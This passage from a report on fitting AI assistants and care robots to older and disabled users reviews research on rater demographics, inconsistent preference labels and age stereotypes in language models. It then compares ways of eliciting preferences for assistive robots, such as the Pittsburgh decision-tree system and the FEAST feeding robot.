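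In real training, replies differ in many ways at once and no program reaches the exact solution, but Ferrara and colleagues observed similar sharpening in an experiment. They signed replies with first names that signalled gender and race, and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured certain names. They then trained a language model on these preferences with direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. The model began with an even split between the groups and ended up using the favoured kind of name with a probability of 0.96.

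### How old the raters are

Some figures on raters' ages exist, mostly for early research. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compiles them for five well-known studies that used human feedback to train or test language models. People aged 65 and over made up 3 per cent of those who gave their age in one study and 1.7 per cent in another. In the other three, there were none among the 28, 21 and 19 people who reported their details. These groups were small, but the 28 people had supplied more than 80 per cent of their study's feedback.

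Kirk and colleagues recruited more widely for their own dataset, PRISM, which contains ratings and survey answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Still, only 106 of them (7.1 per cent) were 65 or over. Comparable figures for today's commercial models do not appear to be public. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that companies reveal little about how they align their models.

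Older people are also scarce in more recent evaluations. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which asked people to compare models' marketing ideas, had 97 evaluations from people aged 65 to 74 and about 9,600 from people aged 25 to 54. Any difference in the older group's preferences could be chance, because the group is so small. Collecting feedback from ordinary users would probably not add many older people, who seem less likely to use language models. In the experiment on moral dilemmas in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 9 of 74 older participants had used a language model before, compared with 47 of 56 younger ones.

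The "65 and over" group also includes very different people. PRISM's participants were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. They needed a laptop or desktop computer, and the task took 70 minutes on average. A retired accountant of 66 might have signed up, but a woman of 90 with a tremor and failing sight probably would not, so her views may be missing even from a dataset with the right proportion of pensioners.

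How much this matters depends on whether age groups want different things. The largest comparison so far suggests they do, to a moderate degree. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models side by side, out of 28 in the study, on a topic of their choice and pick the better one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

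A shift of about three places out of 28 is much smaller than the reversal in the lake example. Petrova and colleagues' oldest group started at age 55, and its members had all joined Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Prolific employs the researchers and benefits from demand for varied participants. The differences might be larger among people who need daily care, but the study did not examine that group separately.

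People of the same age also disagree. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the instructions that PRISM's participants had written, in their own words, for an ideal AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. About 15 per cent mentioned whether the system should seem human, of whom 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Gender, education and cultural region predicted people's requests more consistently than age did. A designer who knows that a resident is 85 therefore has little idea whether she wants her tablet to chat like a friend.

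### Whether a rating records a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the assumption, made so far in this section, that raters know what they like. Their conference paper, *Position*, argues for a change in practice. They draw on a long line of survey research in which people answer questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that some people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations used in RLHF have the same weakness.

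They searched PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, for people who had rated very similar material more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators judged how harmful prompts were. They counted two scores as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and found that 20 per cent of the matched pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the highest possible harm score to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and the lowest to a differently worded request for the same thing.

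In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, so the errors did not cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A model trained on the full group's ratings would therefore have learned a different idea of harm from one trained only on the more consistent annotators' ratings.

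The paper gives better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. Its test of wording used only seven pairs of prompts, and its closest look at repeated ratings covered 44 cases, all chosen because the scores disagreed. Both datasets used sliding scales, on which a careless movement can shift a score by 15 points, whereas in most RLHF, raters only choose the better of two replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have real preferences when one reply is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better model. Consistency also doesn't prove good judgement, since a rater can be consistently prejudiced.

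A defender of current practice could reply that an unsteady preference is still a preference. If someone picks A three times out of four, the Bradley-Terry formula can represent that as a modest reward gap. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the person is weighing real considerations differently on different days, but they object that the formula treats someone who has no view, or who is reacting to the wording, in the same way.

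Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. In eldercare, one rater may also think the helpful reply is one that offers to phone the pharmacy for an older man, while another prefers one that gives him the number so he can make the call. Each could apply their own meaning consistently for years, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference, and the developer would have to ask raters what they meant.

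People may even choose replies that go against their own stated wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that contained factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a rater who wants the truth can reward a fluent error, which is serious if the question is about blood pressure tablets.

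These doubts apply to residents as well as to paid raters. A woman who has never talked to a computer may have no settled view on how formal it should be, so her first answer may be a guess. It is worth asking her again on another day before adjusting an assistant to that answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so this finding gives no reason to trust an old person's answers less than a young person's.

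### What models assume about old age

In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined which stereotypes of ageing general models have learned. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 for 500-word stories on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends. A third of the requests specified an older adult, a third a younger adult, and a third just "a person". Each model wrote three stories per request, for a total of 594.

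When the request gave no age, the main character was typically about 30. Only 15 of the 198 characters were 60 or over, and all 15 came from Gemini. In the stories about older adults, a younger character helped the protagonist in about 55 per cent of cases, and someone of the same age in 8 per cent. Some helpers made decisions for the protagonist. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad". In another, a refrigerator says it has "locked the protein drawer for your protection".

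Older protagonists solved the central problem themselves in 46 per cent of stories and younger ones in 57 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the models imagine older people as recipients of help than that they imagine them as incapable. A story can also describe overprotection to criticise it, as the one with the refrigerator may have done. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimated most of the characters' ages and judged who solved the problem, so the numbers depend partly on its judgement.

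*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) used a task closer to advice than stories are, making models choose between a local custom and a person's own preference. In one scenario, a dinner guest in India would like to start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The researchers varied the people's countries, ages and genders to create 318,720 versions of such scenarios, which they gave to six fairly small models.

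The models sided with the personal preference in 15.4 per cent of cases when the person acting was young and 14.0 per cent when the person was old. With so many trials, this gap of 1.4 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small. The gap was larger in Llama, at 4.3 and 5.3 points in the two halves of the test. The models' explanations for their choices also tended to mention respect and propriety more often when the person was old. In an accompanying survey of 200 people in five countries, age had no significant effect on people's choices.

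Two other results from the same tests matter more when choosing a model for a care home. The choices varied far more between models than between age groups. In one comparison, the share favouring the personal preference ranged from 0.8 to 34.2 per cent across models. The models were also least willing to accept preferences based on comfort or habit, accepting 18.5 per cent of them, compared with 29.9 per cent of those based on taste, style or identity. Many of a resident's preferences are habits, such as eating at noon or sitting in the same chair. A model that gives little weight to habit may therefore serve her badly, even if it treats young and old people alike.

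The test is a limited guide to care. It allowed only two answers, so a model could not suggest that the guest ask the host, and the preferences came from another language model rather than real people. Borah and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction training, which teaches them to act as assistants and often includes human feedback. This training made Llama more willing to accept personal preferences and Mistral less willing, so feedback can shift a model in either direction.

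A developer can easily test a candidate model for assumptions about age before residents use it. She can collect ordinary requests from residents and submit each one twice, once from someone who mentions being 34 and once from someone who mentions being 84. If the model suggests consulting the family only in response to the second version, it is making an assumption about age.

### Comparing the remedies

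Developers and care providers have four main ways to reduce the mismatch between a general model and the person who will use it.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| More representative raters | Older and disabled raters, including people who cannot manage a long online task | A minority can still lose the vote |
| Models of individual annotators | A record of who made each comparison | A new user has made none, and a prejudice that all raters share can pass for quality |
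| Personal instructions or memory | A few sentences about what the person wants | People may not be able to describe their wishes, and a label such as "elderly" invites stereotypes |
| Fine-tuning on one person | Many examples from that person, and technical upkeep | Too little data, and changes that are hard to inspect or undo |

Recruiting more older raters is worthwhile, but it helps less than one might hope. Suppose 20 of the 100 raters in the lake example are old, instead of five, and opinions within each group stay the same. The share choosing A falls from 77 to 68 per cent and the reward gap falls to about 0.75, but the trained model still adds the safety advice 82 per cent of the time. If half the raters were old, the votes would tie, and the model would give everyone the wrong reply about half the time or more, though individual results would vary by chance.

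It is cheaper to keep the same raters and give the older ones more weight, as Petrova and colleagues did when they adjusted their results to match census data. This works if the sample includes many older people. If it includes only five, one person changing their mind would cut the older group's support for B from 80 to 60 per cent, and the weighting would magnify the error.

The second remedy is to record which annotator made each choice. Ferrara and colleagues gave each annotator a score for how much they favour a particular feature, such as long answers. When an annotator who likes long answers picks the longer reply, training gives that choice less weight, because the annotator's taste explains part of it. Training gives the choice more weight when the same annotator picks the shorter reply. In the experiment with planted names, the method removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift that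 ordinary training had caused. With 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the drift towards longer answers.

However, the developer must name the feature in advance and can learn from the votes only how annotators differ from each other. If all of them like safety advice, nobody can tell from their votes whether the advice makes a reply better or the annotators share a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that lowering every annotator's bias and raising the reward for the feature by the same amount leaves every predicted vote unchanged. By default, their method keeps the feature as common as it was in the starting model, and a developer who wants another rate must choose it. In eldercare, somebody therefore has to decide how much unrequested safety advice is right, because the annotators' votes can't be used to determine it.

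The method also produces a single model for everyone. A developer could instead fit a separate reward to each group, but older people with different preferences would still be pooled together. In the lake example, a model trained only on the five older raters would give the plain answer 94 per cent of the time, so the fifth rater, who wanted the advice, would rarely get it.

Personal instructions avoid the vote. A resident, or someone helping her, writes a few sentences for the model, such as "Answer the question I asked. Mention safety only if I ask, or if there is ice." Instructions can include conditions, which a choice between two replies cannot record. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often used conditions to separate what a system should do by default from what it should do on request. About 12 per cent of participants asked for some form of customisation. The resident can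 also read, correct or delete her instructions.

Memory works in much the same way, except that the system writes the notes itself from earlier conversations. This saves the resident from writing them, but the system may get preferences wrong. For instance, if a night nurse borrows the tablet, the system could record her tastes as the resident's.

Instructions depend on people knowing and describing what they want. Kirk and colleagues found that the qualities people called important in a survey correlated only weakly with those they said had guided their choices in conversation, although the task's design may partly explain this. The base model's habits can also persist despite instructions, and a badly written instruction can make them worse. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked three models to write about climate change for different age groups. Messages for older people leaned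 towards warmth and tradition, while those for young people were more assertive. Borah and colleagues found that telling models to adopt a person's country, age and gender brought some models' answers closer to those of real people in that group but moved others' further away.

Instructions are therefore safer when they state the wish and leave out the age. "Use short sentences, because I am hard of hearing" specifies what the model should do. If the user instead writes "I am an 84-year-old widow", the model has to guess what she wants and may produce the patronising speech discussed in a later section.

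Fine-tuning on one person's feedback changes the model itself and needs far more material. Suppose a resident compares ten pairs of replies and chooses the plain one eight times. Her true rate of preferring plain answers could reasonably be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, so she might have no preference at all. A model trained heavily on those ten choices would learn chance patterns in them as well as her taste. If she later changes her mind, the developer must train the model again, because it has no written record of the preference that someone could delete. Fine-tuning makes more sense when a person has already left a large record, as with a model that learns someone's way of speaking.

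It makes sense for most care homes to compare several general models on residents' own requests, choose the one that needs the least correcting, and then add short personal instructions. Improving how raters are recruited is a job for the large developers, and it would give a better starting point to residents who never write instructions. Those residents may be the majority, since the people who have the most trouble using a tablet are also the least likely to change its settings.

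## Asking a person what they want and turning the answer into behaviour

Personal instructions help only if somebody has found out what the person wants. Designers can guess instead. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) is a simulator in which virtual robots learn to feed, wash and dress virtual people. It represents the people's preferences as fixed penalties, with a weight of 1 for spilling food and 0.25 for moving fast. That is reasonable in a simulation, but real diners differ in the speed they want or need. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with people who might use a feeding robot. One wanted it to go as fast as it could until the last moments before it reached the mouth. Another, who had a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe for breathing), had to eat slowly.

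There are several ways to ask, and they give a system different things to work with.

| Way of asking | Example | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | "Should the robot approach slowly, at medium speed or fast?" | One setting per question |
| Pairwise comparison | "Here are two approaches. Which do you prefer?" | A choice, from which a program infers the settings |
| Free speech | "What did you think of that?" | A remark that needs interpreting |
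| Demonstration | "Show the robot the signal you want to use." | Recorded examples |
| Preference inventory | "How important is it to you to choose your own bedtime?" | A rating of importance |

### Inventories of everyday life

Care homes already use inventories to record residents' preferences. The Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory (PELI) measures how much various parts of daily life matter to older people, and its nursing-home version has 72 items. The Minimum Data Set, the standard assessment of nursing-home residents in the United States, includes a shorter interview. It has 16 items, one of which covers how important it is to the resident to choose what clothes to wear, according to AAPC's *Heed 4 Tips to Bolster Your Coding of Interview for Daily Preferences*, a newsletter article for people who complete the forms. The interview is still current; Brooks (2026), in *MDS 3.0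 Training 2026*, taught it in North Carolina from the October 2025 edition of the official manual.

Residents choose from five answers listed on the *Interview for Daily and Activity Preferences Cue Card* from CMS, the federal agency responsible for the assessment. Four range from "very important" to "not important at all". The fifth, "important, but can't do or no choice", lets a resident who has to go to bed early because there aren't enough staff report that choosing a bedtime matters to them but isn't possible.

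When a resident answers with a story, AAPC advises the interviewer to summarise it and ask which of the five options fits best. A talking assistant could copy this technique, known as echoing. If a resident gives no answer or a nonsensical one to three or more items, the interview counts as incomplete. CMS's *Section F*, an older chapter of the manual, allows relatives or staff to answer for residents who cannot report their preferences, although relatives' guesses are often wrong. Photographs may let more people answer for themselves. *Variety of Identifying and Assessing Preferences of Everyday Living of Older Adults* (Roes and Van Haitsma, 2021) describes a version of the PELI with pictures for people who have difficulty communicating. A resident who rejects a photograph of a large dog might still love a cat, so the choice of picture matters.

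When a person rates a choice as important, an assistant learns that it should ask before acting, but not what the person would choose. A woman who says that choosing her clothes is very important has not said which clothes she likes, so somebody still has to ask her.

Adding the ratings together is also risky. *Validating the Preferences Assessment Tool for Nursing Home Residents* (Duan, Ng and Shippee, 2019) analysed the assessments of 8,829 long-stay residents in Minnesota. It tested whether the questions on routine measure a general need for autonomy and whether those on activities measure a need for meaningful things to do. Most questions separated residents with strong needs from those with weak ones, but the questions on family involvement in care planning, snacks, pets, news and reading did so poorly. A home should therefore be wary of including snacks in an "autonomy score", although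 a resident's answer about snacks or pets is still good evidence about that particular preference.

Group averages are a poor substitute for interviewing the person. *Patterns of preference importance ratings among African-American and White nursing home residents* (Hicks, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 317 residents. The two groups' ratings showed no statistically significant difference on 46 of the 72 items, and African-American residents rated the other 26 as more important. *Testing a Preference Tool in Different Care Settings in Germany* (Bergmann, Stacke and colleagues, 2021), a pilot with 48 people, found that ratings differed between nursing homes, home care and day care. This is a reason to repeat the interview after a move, although such a small comparison cannot show that moving changes what a person wants.

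Somebody also has to pass the answers on to whoever is working that day. *We Read His PAL Card at the Funeral* (Abbott and Degenholtz, 2019) describes cards that summarise a resident's likes and dislikes for the whole care team, which 43 nursing-home providers tried. It also reports that since 2016 Ohio has based part of its Medicaid payments to nursing homes on whether they use the PELI. This rewards homes for asking, but staff may still not act on the answers. *From Micro to Macro* (Abbott and Williams, 2020) brings together research that points to shift assignments and care workers' avoidance of risk as obstacles.

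For a designer, the largest weakness of inventories is that they don't show trade-offs. *Aged care residents' prioritization of care* points out that residents can give every item the highest rating. If a man rates both a quiet breakfast and company at breakfast as very important, neither staff nor an assistant deciding whether to start a conversation can tell which he would give up.

### Choosing between examples

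A comparison forces a choice. It also avoids words such as "slow", which mean different things to different people.

In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) had people rank three robot movements at a time. Their program describes each movement by a few numerical features, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds the results to get a reward. It learns a person's preferences by estimating the weights. The program treats a ranking as a series of choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. The probability of choosing a movement first is e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of e raised to the reward of each option.

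Suppose three movements have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The probability that the person chooses the best one first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 67 per cent. The probability that they then choose the second over the third is 73 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 49 per cent chance of ranking all three from best to worst, compared with 17 per cent if the person ranked at random. After each real ranking, the program assigns more probability to weights that would have made that ranking likely.

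The program must also decide which movements to show next. A common method picks the set whose ranking should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. In Dennler and colleagues' simulations, this method learned the preferences, but the movements it showed got no better on average over 30 rankings. A person using it would keep seeing bad options and might conclude that their rankings were being ignored. Dennler and colleagues therefore combined it with a method that moves towards options the person has ranked highly. On a scale from 0 to 8, participants rated the robot's adaptation to them 5.18 with the combined method and 4.48 with the first one. The 14 participants were aged 19 to 32, and the paper does not describe any of them as disabled, so we can infer little from the study about how many rankings a tired person of 85 would complete.

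Adding up scores for separate features also misses preferences about combinations. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) gives the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it startles them. A program that scores speed and silence separately would rank the fast, silent robot first. Comparing every option with every other can catch such cases, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 18 options make 153.

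### Three methods tried by people with paralysis

Shankar and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh compared a questionnaire, pairwise comparison and free speech in a study of ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Seven were women, and the average age was 45. On a standard measure of independence, they averaged 48 out of 91 for physical tasks and 34 out of 35 for communication and social cognition. The participants therefore had severe physical limitations but could readily follow and discuss what they saw, so the study provides no evidence about people with dementia.

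The participants watched videos in which a wheeled robot with an arm fetched objects in a kitchen and brought them to a seated user. They gave their preferences for how fast the robot moved, how often it announced what it was doing and how much distance it kept. Everyone tried all three methods, in varying order.

The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and participants used it to choose a level for each setting in seven parts of the task. Free speech took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Participants watched the task in phases and said or typed whatever they thought, in responses that ranged from 4 to 226 words. Pairwise comparison required 153 choices for full coverage, but the researchers stopped each person after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then participants had made about 41 choices. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

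Participants also rated their workload on six scales, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. Free speech scored better than pairwise comparison on all six. Compared with the questionnaire, free speech had lower average mental and physical demand, and people felt they had performed better, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who had just finished the pairwise task and was exhausted. Without that person, free speech did better on effort and frustration too. With only ten participants, and one removed after the fact, the difference between free speech and the questionnaire is too small to say which was better.

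The study tested the most laborious form of pairwise comparison, in which a person sees every pair, and this took nearly two hours. Programs that select informative pairs need fewer comparisons. Shankar and colleagues argue that even these programs are too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they did not test one. A shorter set of well-chosen comparisons might be bearable.

The questionnaire was the fastest method, and it was easy. The researchers object that someone must write new questions for every new ability of the robot, and that the answers give a fixed value for each situation without a reason. A care home could sensibly use the questionnaire for a device with three settings. Letting people say what they want in their own words becomes more useful when a device has more settings, or when a person wants something that nobody thought to ask about.

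### From a remark to a rule

A remark needs interpreting before a robot can use it, because the same words can call for different changes. Shankar and colleagues discuss the reaction "that scared me, it's too fast!" A man who cannot move out of the way may need the robot to slow down near his wheelchair, while a man who dislikes surprises might accept the same speed if the robot announced itself first. Slowing the robot whenever it approaches, the obvious response, may not be the best change for either of them.

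The Pittsburgh system therefore looks for the reason first. Its inputs are the user's background from an intake interview, a list of the phases of the task, a list of the settings with their permitted values, and a transcript of what the user said. For each phase in turn, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the relevant facts into the categories of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a professional standard for describing how a person's abilities, habits and surroundings affect daily activities. If the user says they feel unsafe when the robot is on their left, for instance, the model files that under values and beliefs.

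Next, the model generates what Shankar and colleagues call beliefs, each with a default setting, any exceptions and a reason. In one example, the robot keeps a medium distance by default and a large distance when it approaches the user's side, because the user had expressed discomfort about the robot entering their personal space.

The model then turns the beliefs into a decision tree for each setting, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a value for that setting. The tree for this example has one question, whether the robot is approaching the user's side. If it is, the distance is large; otherwise, it is medium. The robot's ordinary control software can follow the tree without consulting a language model, so the same situation always produces the same setting. A user or carer can also read the tree.

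Language models give different answers on different runs, so the system repeats the whole process ten times. A second model, GPT-5.1, scores each set of trees on whether every question tests one observable condition, whether the branches are distinct, and whether every path ends in a permitted value. The system keeps the set with the highest score. If none of the ten is perfect, it stops and flags the trees for human review.

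This last check covers only the form of the trees. The second model is instructed to ignore the clinical reasoning, so a well-formed tree that speeds up the robot for a frightened man could get full marks. In the study, people checked the meaning. Two experts compared the final trees with all 42 beliefs and found that every belief had been preserved. Three occupational therapists reviewed the results for all ten participants and judged that they matched the stated preferences without posing practical risks. The participants mostly found the settings appropriate and said they would be willing to use the robot.

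The therapists had two criticisms that are in tension with respecting preferences. They would have liked the system to adjust some settings from the diagnosis alone, before the user had said anything, and to make fewer announcements as the user grew comfortable. Reducing announcements may be sensible if the robot asks first. Adjusting settings from the diagnosis alone treats a diagnosis as if it were a preference, just as a general model does with age when it infers what someone wants from the fact that they are 84.

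Participants judged the resulting behaviour from videos and descriptions and did not live with it. A hidden operator controlled the robot's arm during filming. The researchers did not compare the robot's final behaviour with what the other methods would have produced, partly because the pairwise data were incomplete. They report that translating remarks directly, without the clinical step, caused serious errors in early trials, but they ran no formal comparison. The method may well produce better settings than a questionnaire, but the evidence so far shows only that its settings are acceptable.

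The study also required people who could speak or type. The system coped with small transcription errors caused by mildly slurred speech, but Shankar and colleagues did not test it with people who rely on communication aids. There is little evidence from older people. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) summarises a trial of VoicePilot, in which 11 older adults gave spoken instructions to a feeding robot. The trial showed the idea was workable, but there were delays, and ambiguous commands made the robot act in unintended ways.

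### A feeding robot that takes requests

The Pittsburgh system collects feedback once and then keeps the rules fixed. FEAST, a feeding robot built by Jenamani and colleagues, accepts requests before and during a meal. Its arm can bring food on a fork, hold a cup with a straw, or hold a cloth near the diner's mouth for wiping.

To learn what people would ask for, the researchers showed videos of the robot to 21 people who need help with eating and discussed the videos with them at length. Two were members of the research team. The other 19 were aged 20 to 62 and had conditions such as cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and muscular dystrophy. The group's requests fell into 46 types, ranging from the size of a bite to whether the robot should speak.

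By the researchers' own count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier feeding systems. Some of the difference comes from drinking and mouth wiping, which the earlier systems did not attempt. The ten types FEAST cannot handle include control by eye gaze, finger food, keeping the meal warm and learning preferences over time. One of the earlier systems let users save settings for different places and switch between them, while FEAST needed a researcher to reload them. The count covers only whether a system can respond to a type of request, not how reliably it does so.

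Over five days in January 2025, FEAST served six meals in the homes of the two team members, Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, and Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury in the neck. They ate some meals alone, some in front of the television and some with company. About 89 per cent of the robot's attempts to pick up food succeeded, as did about 93 per cent of its attempts to deliver it. Both said the robot gave them more control over the meal and a greater sense of independence than their human caregivers did, and Howe found it easier to tell the robot what he wanted.

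Whitneck and Howe are co-authors of the paper and had worked with the team since 2022, so they knew the robot far better than a new user would. Even so, researchers had to step in 18 times over the six meals, mostly to deal with faults in the hardware or the web page, and answered 20 questions. They abandoned another meal when the robot arm fell. An occupational therapist who was new to FEAST later invented ten situations and adapted the robot to all of them, but she was imagining other people's needs.

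### What happens to "the robot is too slow"

FEAST carries out each skill, such as picking up a bite, by following a behaviour tree, which is a flow chart of actions and checks. The tree for picking up a bite has three adjustable settings: the speed (low, medium or high), how long the robot waits before continuing by itself (5 to 100 seconds), and whether it asks for confirmation.

Suppose a diner says the robot is too slow. The complaint doesn't name a setting, so FEAST first has a language model, GPT-4o, restate it as a specific change to the robot's software. FEAST then gives the model the request and the behaviour trees, and the model proposes changes in a fixed format. These might set the speed to high for picking up the fork, picking up food, bringing it to the mouth and putting the fork away.

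An ordinary program checks that the proposed skills and settings exist. If they don't, it returns the error to the language model, which can try again up to three times. The program then checks that each new value is within the permitted range. It would accept "high", for example, but not "twice as fast as high". FEAST applies the changes that pass, and the diner's screen shows a short summary, written by the language model, of what did and did not change.

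The log of the home trial records that, at the first meal, Whitneck asked the robot to "Feed me as fast as you can". The summary reported that drinks and wipes would now be faster but that the change had failed for the fork. Whitneck asked how to speed up feeding, read the answer, and tried again with "Increase speed to high when feeding with a utensil", which worked at least for picking up food. When the occupational therapist later asked the robot to be as fast as possible, every tool sped up at the first attempt.

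A change can pass every check and still be wrong. Whitneck wanted to press a button to signal the end of a sip, but the model applied the button to food and wiping as well. It took five requests and two questions to get the right combination. Howe wanted to remove confirmation screens, but one of his requests began "Top show continue confirmation pages", apparently a garbled "Stop showing", and the robot added confirmations. The safety check allowed this because the value was valid.

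Both diners noticed these errors because they could read a summary of what had changed. The method therefore depends on the summary, but a language model writes that too and can get it wrong. It would be safer to also show the new settings directly from the software. Diners who cannot read a tablet while eating need another way to check the changes. During one meal, Howe could not see the screen because the cloth was at his mouth, and he suggested a small display on the robot's gripper.

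Some requests fail because no setting matches what the person wants. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on the potato wedges and less on the chicken. FEAST had one setting for how deep to dip, so that setting needed adjusting between bites. The developers had not provided a way for the amount of sauce to depend on the food, so better language understanding would not have helped.

### Showing instead of telling

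Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. Dennler and colleagues list demonstrations and physical corrections among the ways to teach a robot how to move, but many of the people who need a robot arm cannot guide one by hand. FEAST instead lets them teach the robot a personal signal by demonstrating one they can make.

By default, FEAST treats an open mouth as the signal that the diner is ready. Howe found that talking could trigger this signal by mistake, so he created a new one, holding his mouth open for five seconds. To add a gesture, a user names it, describes it in a sentence, and records three to five examples of it and three to five examples of other movements. A language model writes a small program to recognise the gesture, and FEAST tests the program on the recordings. In this test, the program for Howe's gesture was 83 per cent accurate. Whitneck kept the default signal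 because it required a very wide mouth and talking did not set it off.

In a separate test with eight gestures, detectors fitted to the individual scored 0.90 and detectors without personal adjustment scored 0.63 on a measure that combines missed signals and false alarms (1 is perfect). The three people in this test had no disabilities and imitated restricted movement while strapped into a wheelchair, so the size of the benefit for disabled users is uncertain. A few examples recorded in one afternoon may not show how a person moves when tired, and anyone whose condition is progressing will need to record new ones.

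### Fixed limits and what they cost

The language model in FEAST can change only the settings that the developers have listed, within ranges they have fixed. It can also add three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a withdrawal of the arm from positions the team has tested. It never moves the arm directly. These limits matter because language models sometimes misunderstand or invent things, and this one adjusts a robot that brings a fork to someone's face. Developers can't test every sentence a diner might say, so they restrict the model to options they can test, such as three speeds. A misunderstanding can still make a meal annoying, but it can't cause an untested movement. Other safeguards, including emergency stop buttons and a fork that breaks away under excessive force, cover faults in the robot itself.

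The limits cause problems for people whose needs lie outside the range. Whitneck asked the robot to bring everything as close as possible, and it stopped 7 centimetres from the mouth. That was still too far, so the researchers lowered the limit to 6. Whitneck needed that extra centimetre to use the robot, and only someone with access to the software could provide it. The occupational therapist asked for the wiping cloth to stop 3 centimetres from the face, and the robot refused. When she asked how close it could come, it answered 15 centimetres.

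These refusals may have been right. If a robot cannot locate a moving face precisely, a gap of 3 centimetres can close, and the diner cannot judge that risk by looking. But the same mechanism also enforces limits that have little to do with injury. For a dinner with company, Whitneck set the wait between bites to 100 seconds, the maximum allowed, but wanted much longer. A longer wait seems unlikely to endanger anyone, and whoever set the limit presumably thought 100 seconds was generous.

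Developers should therefore record the reason for each limit and who may change it. Nobody at the dinner table should be able to change a limit on force. A therapist might adjust a distance after watching the person eat, and the diner should be able to set a waiting time on their own. Without a recorded reason, a family cannot tell a tested safety margin from a guess, and a diner who understands a risk and wants to accept it may face hard paternalism that nobody consciously chose. The home trial had researchers in the room to change the numbers, but most households will not have that help.

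### When the diner says nothing

When a diner does not answer, FEAST continues the meal by default. It proposes the next bite on the screen and picks it up after 10 seconds without a response. After a bite or a sip, it counts down another 10 seconds and then repeats the same task. The standard settings also require the diner to open their mouth before FEAST puts food in it.

A robot that continues unless interrupted spares the user from pressing a button for every mouthful, which is hard work for someone like Howe, who controls a tablet with small movements of the nose. One interview participant wanted the robot to make more decisions when other people were present, so that conversation could go on. But another disliked hitting a switch and then waiting for something to happen, which "makes me then feel like I'm no longer in control". The countdown can have the same effect, because the machine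 sets the pace and the person can only interrupt it. Even with a countdown of 100 seconds, Whitneck kept watching it during the dinner with company while trying to follow the conversation. Most systems in which a person and a machine share control of movement involve this trade-off between control and efficiency.

Silence is also ambiguous. A diner may be content, telling a story, or struggling to reach the button before the time runs out. Ten seconds is short for someone with a tremor or slow speech, and the people most likely to miss the deadline also find it hardest to object afterwards. Waiting is the safer default for a new user, because an unwanted pause does less harm than an unwanted spoonful. Once she knows the robot, she can decide whether silence should mean "carry on", and choose differently for a quiet lunch and a dinner with friends. The software should record bites that followed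 a countdown separately from bites she asked for, so that nobody mistakes a slow response for a wish to eat every ten seconds.

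## Sharing control of movement

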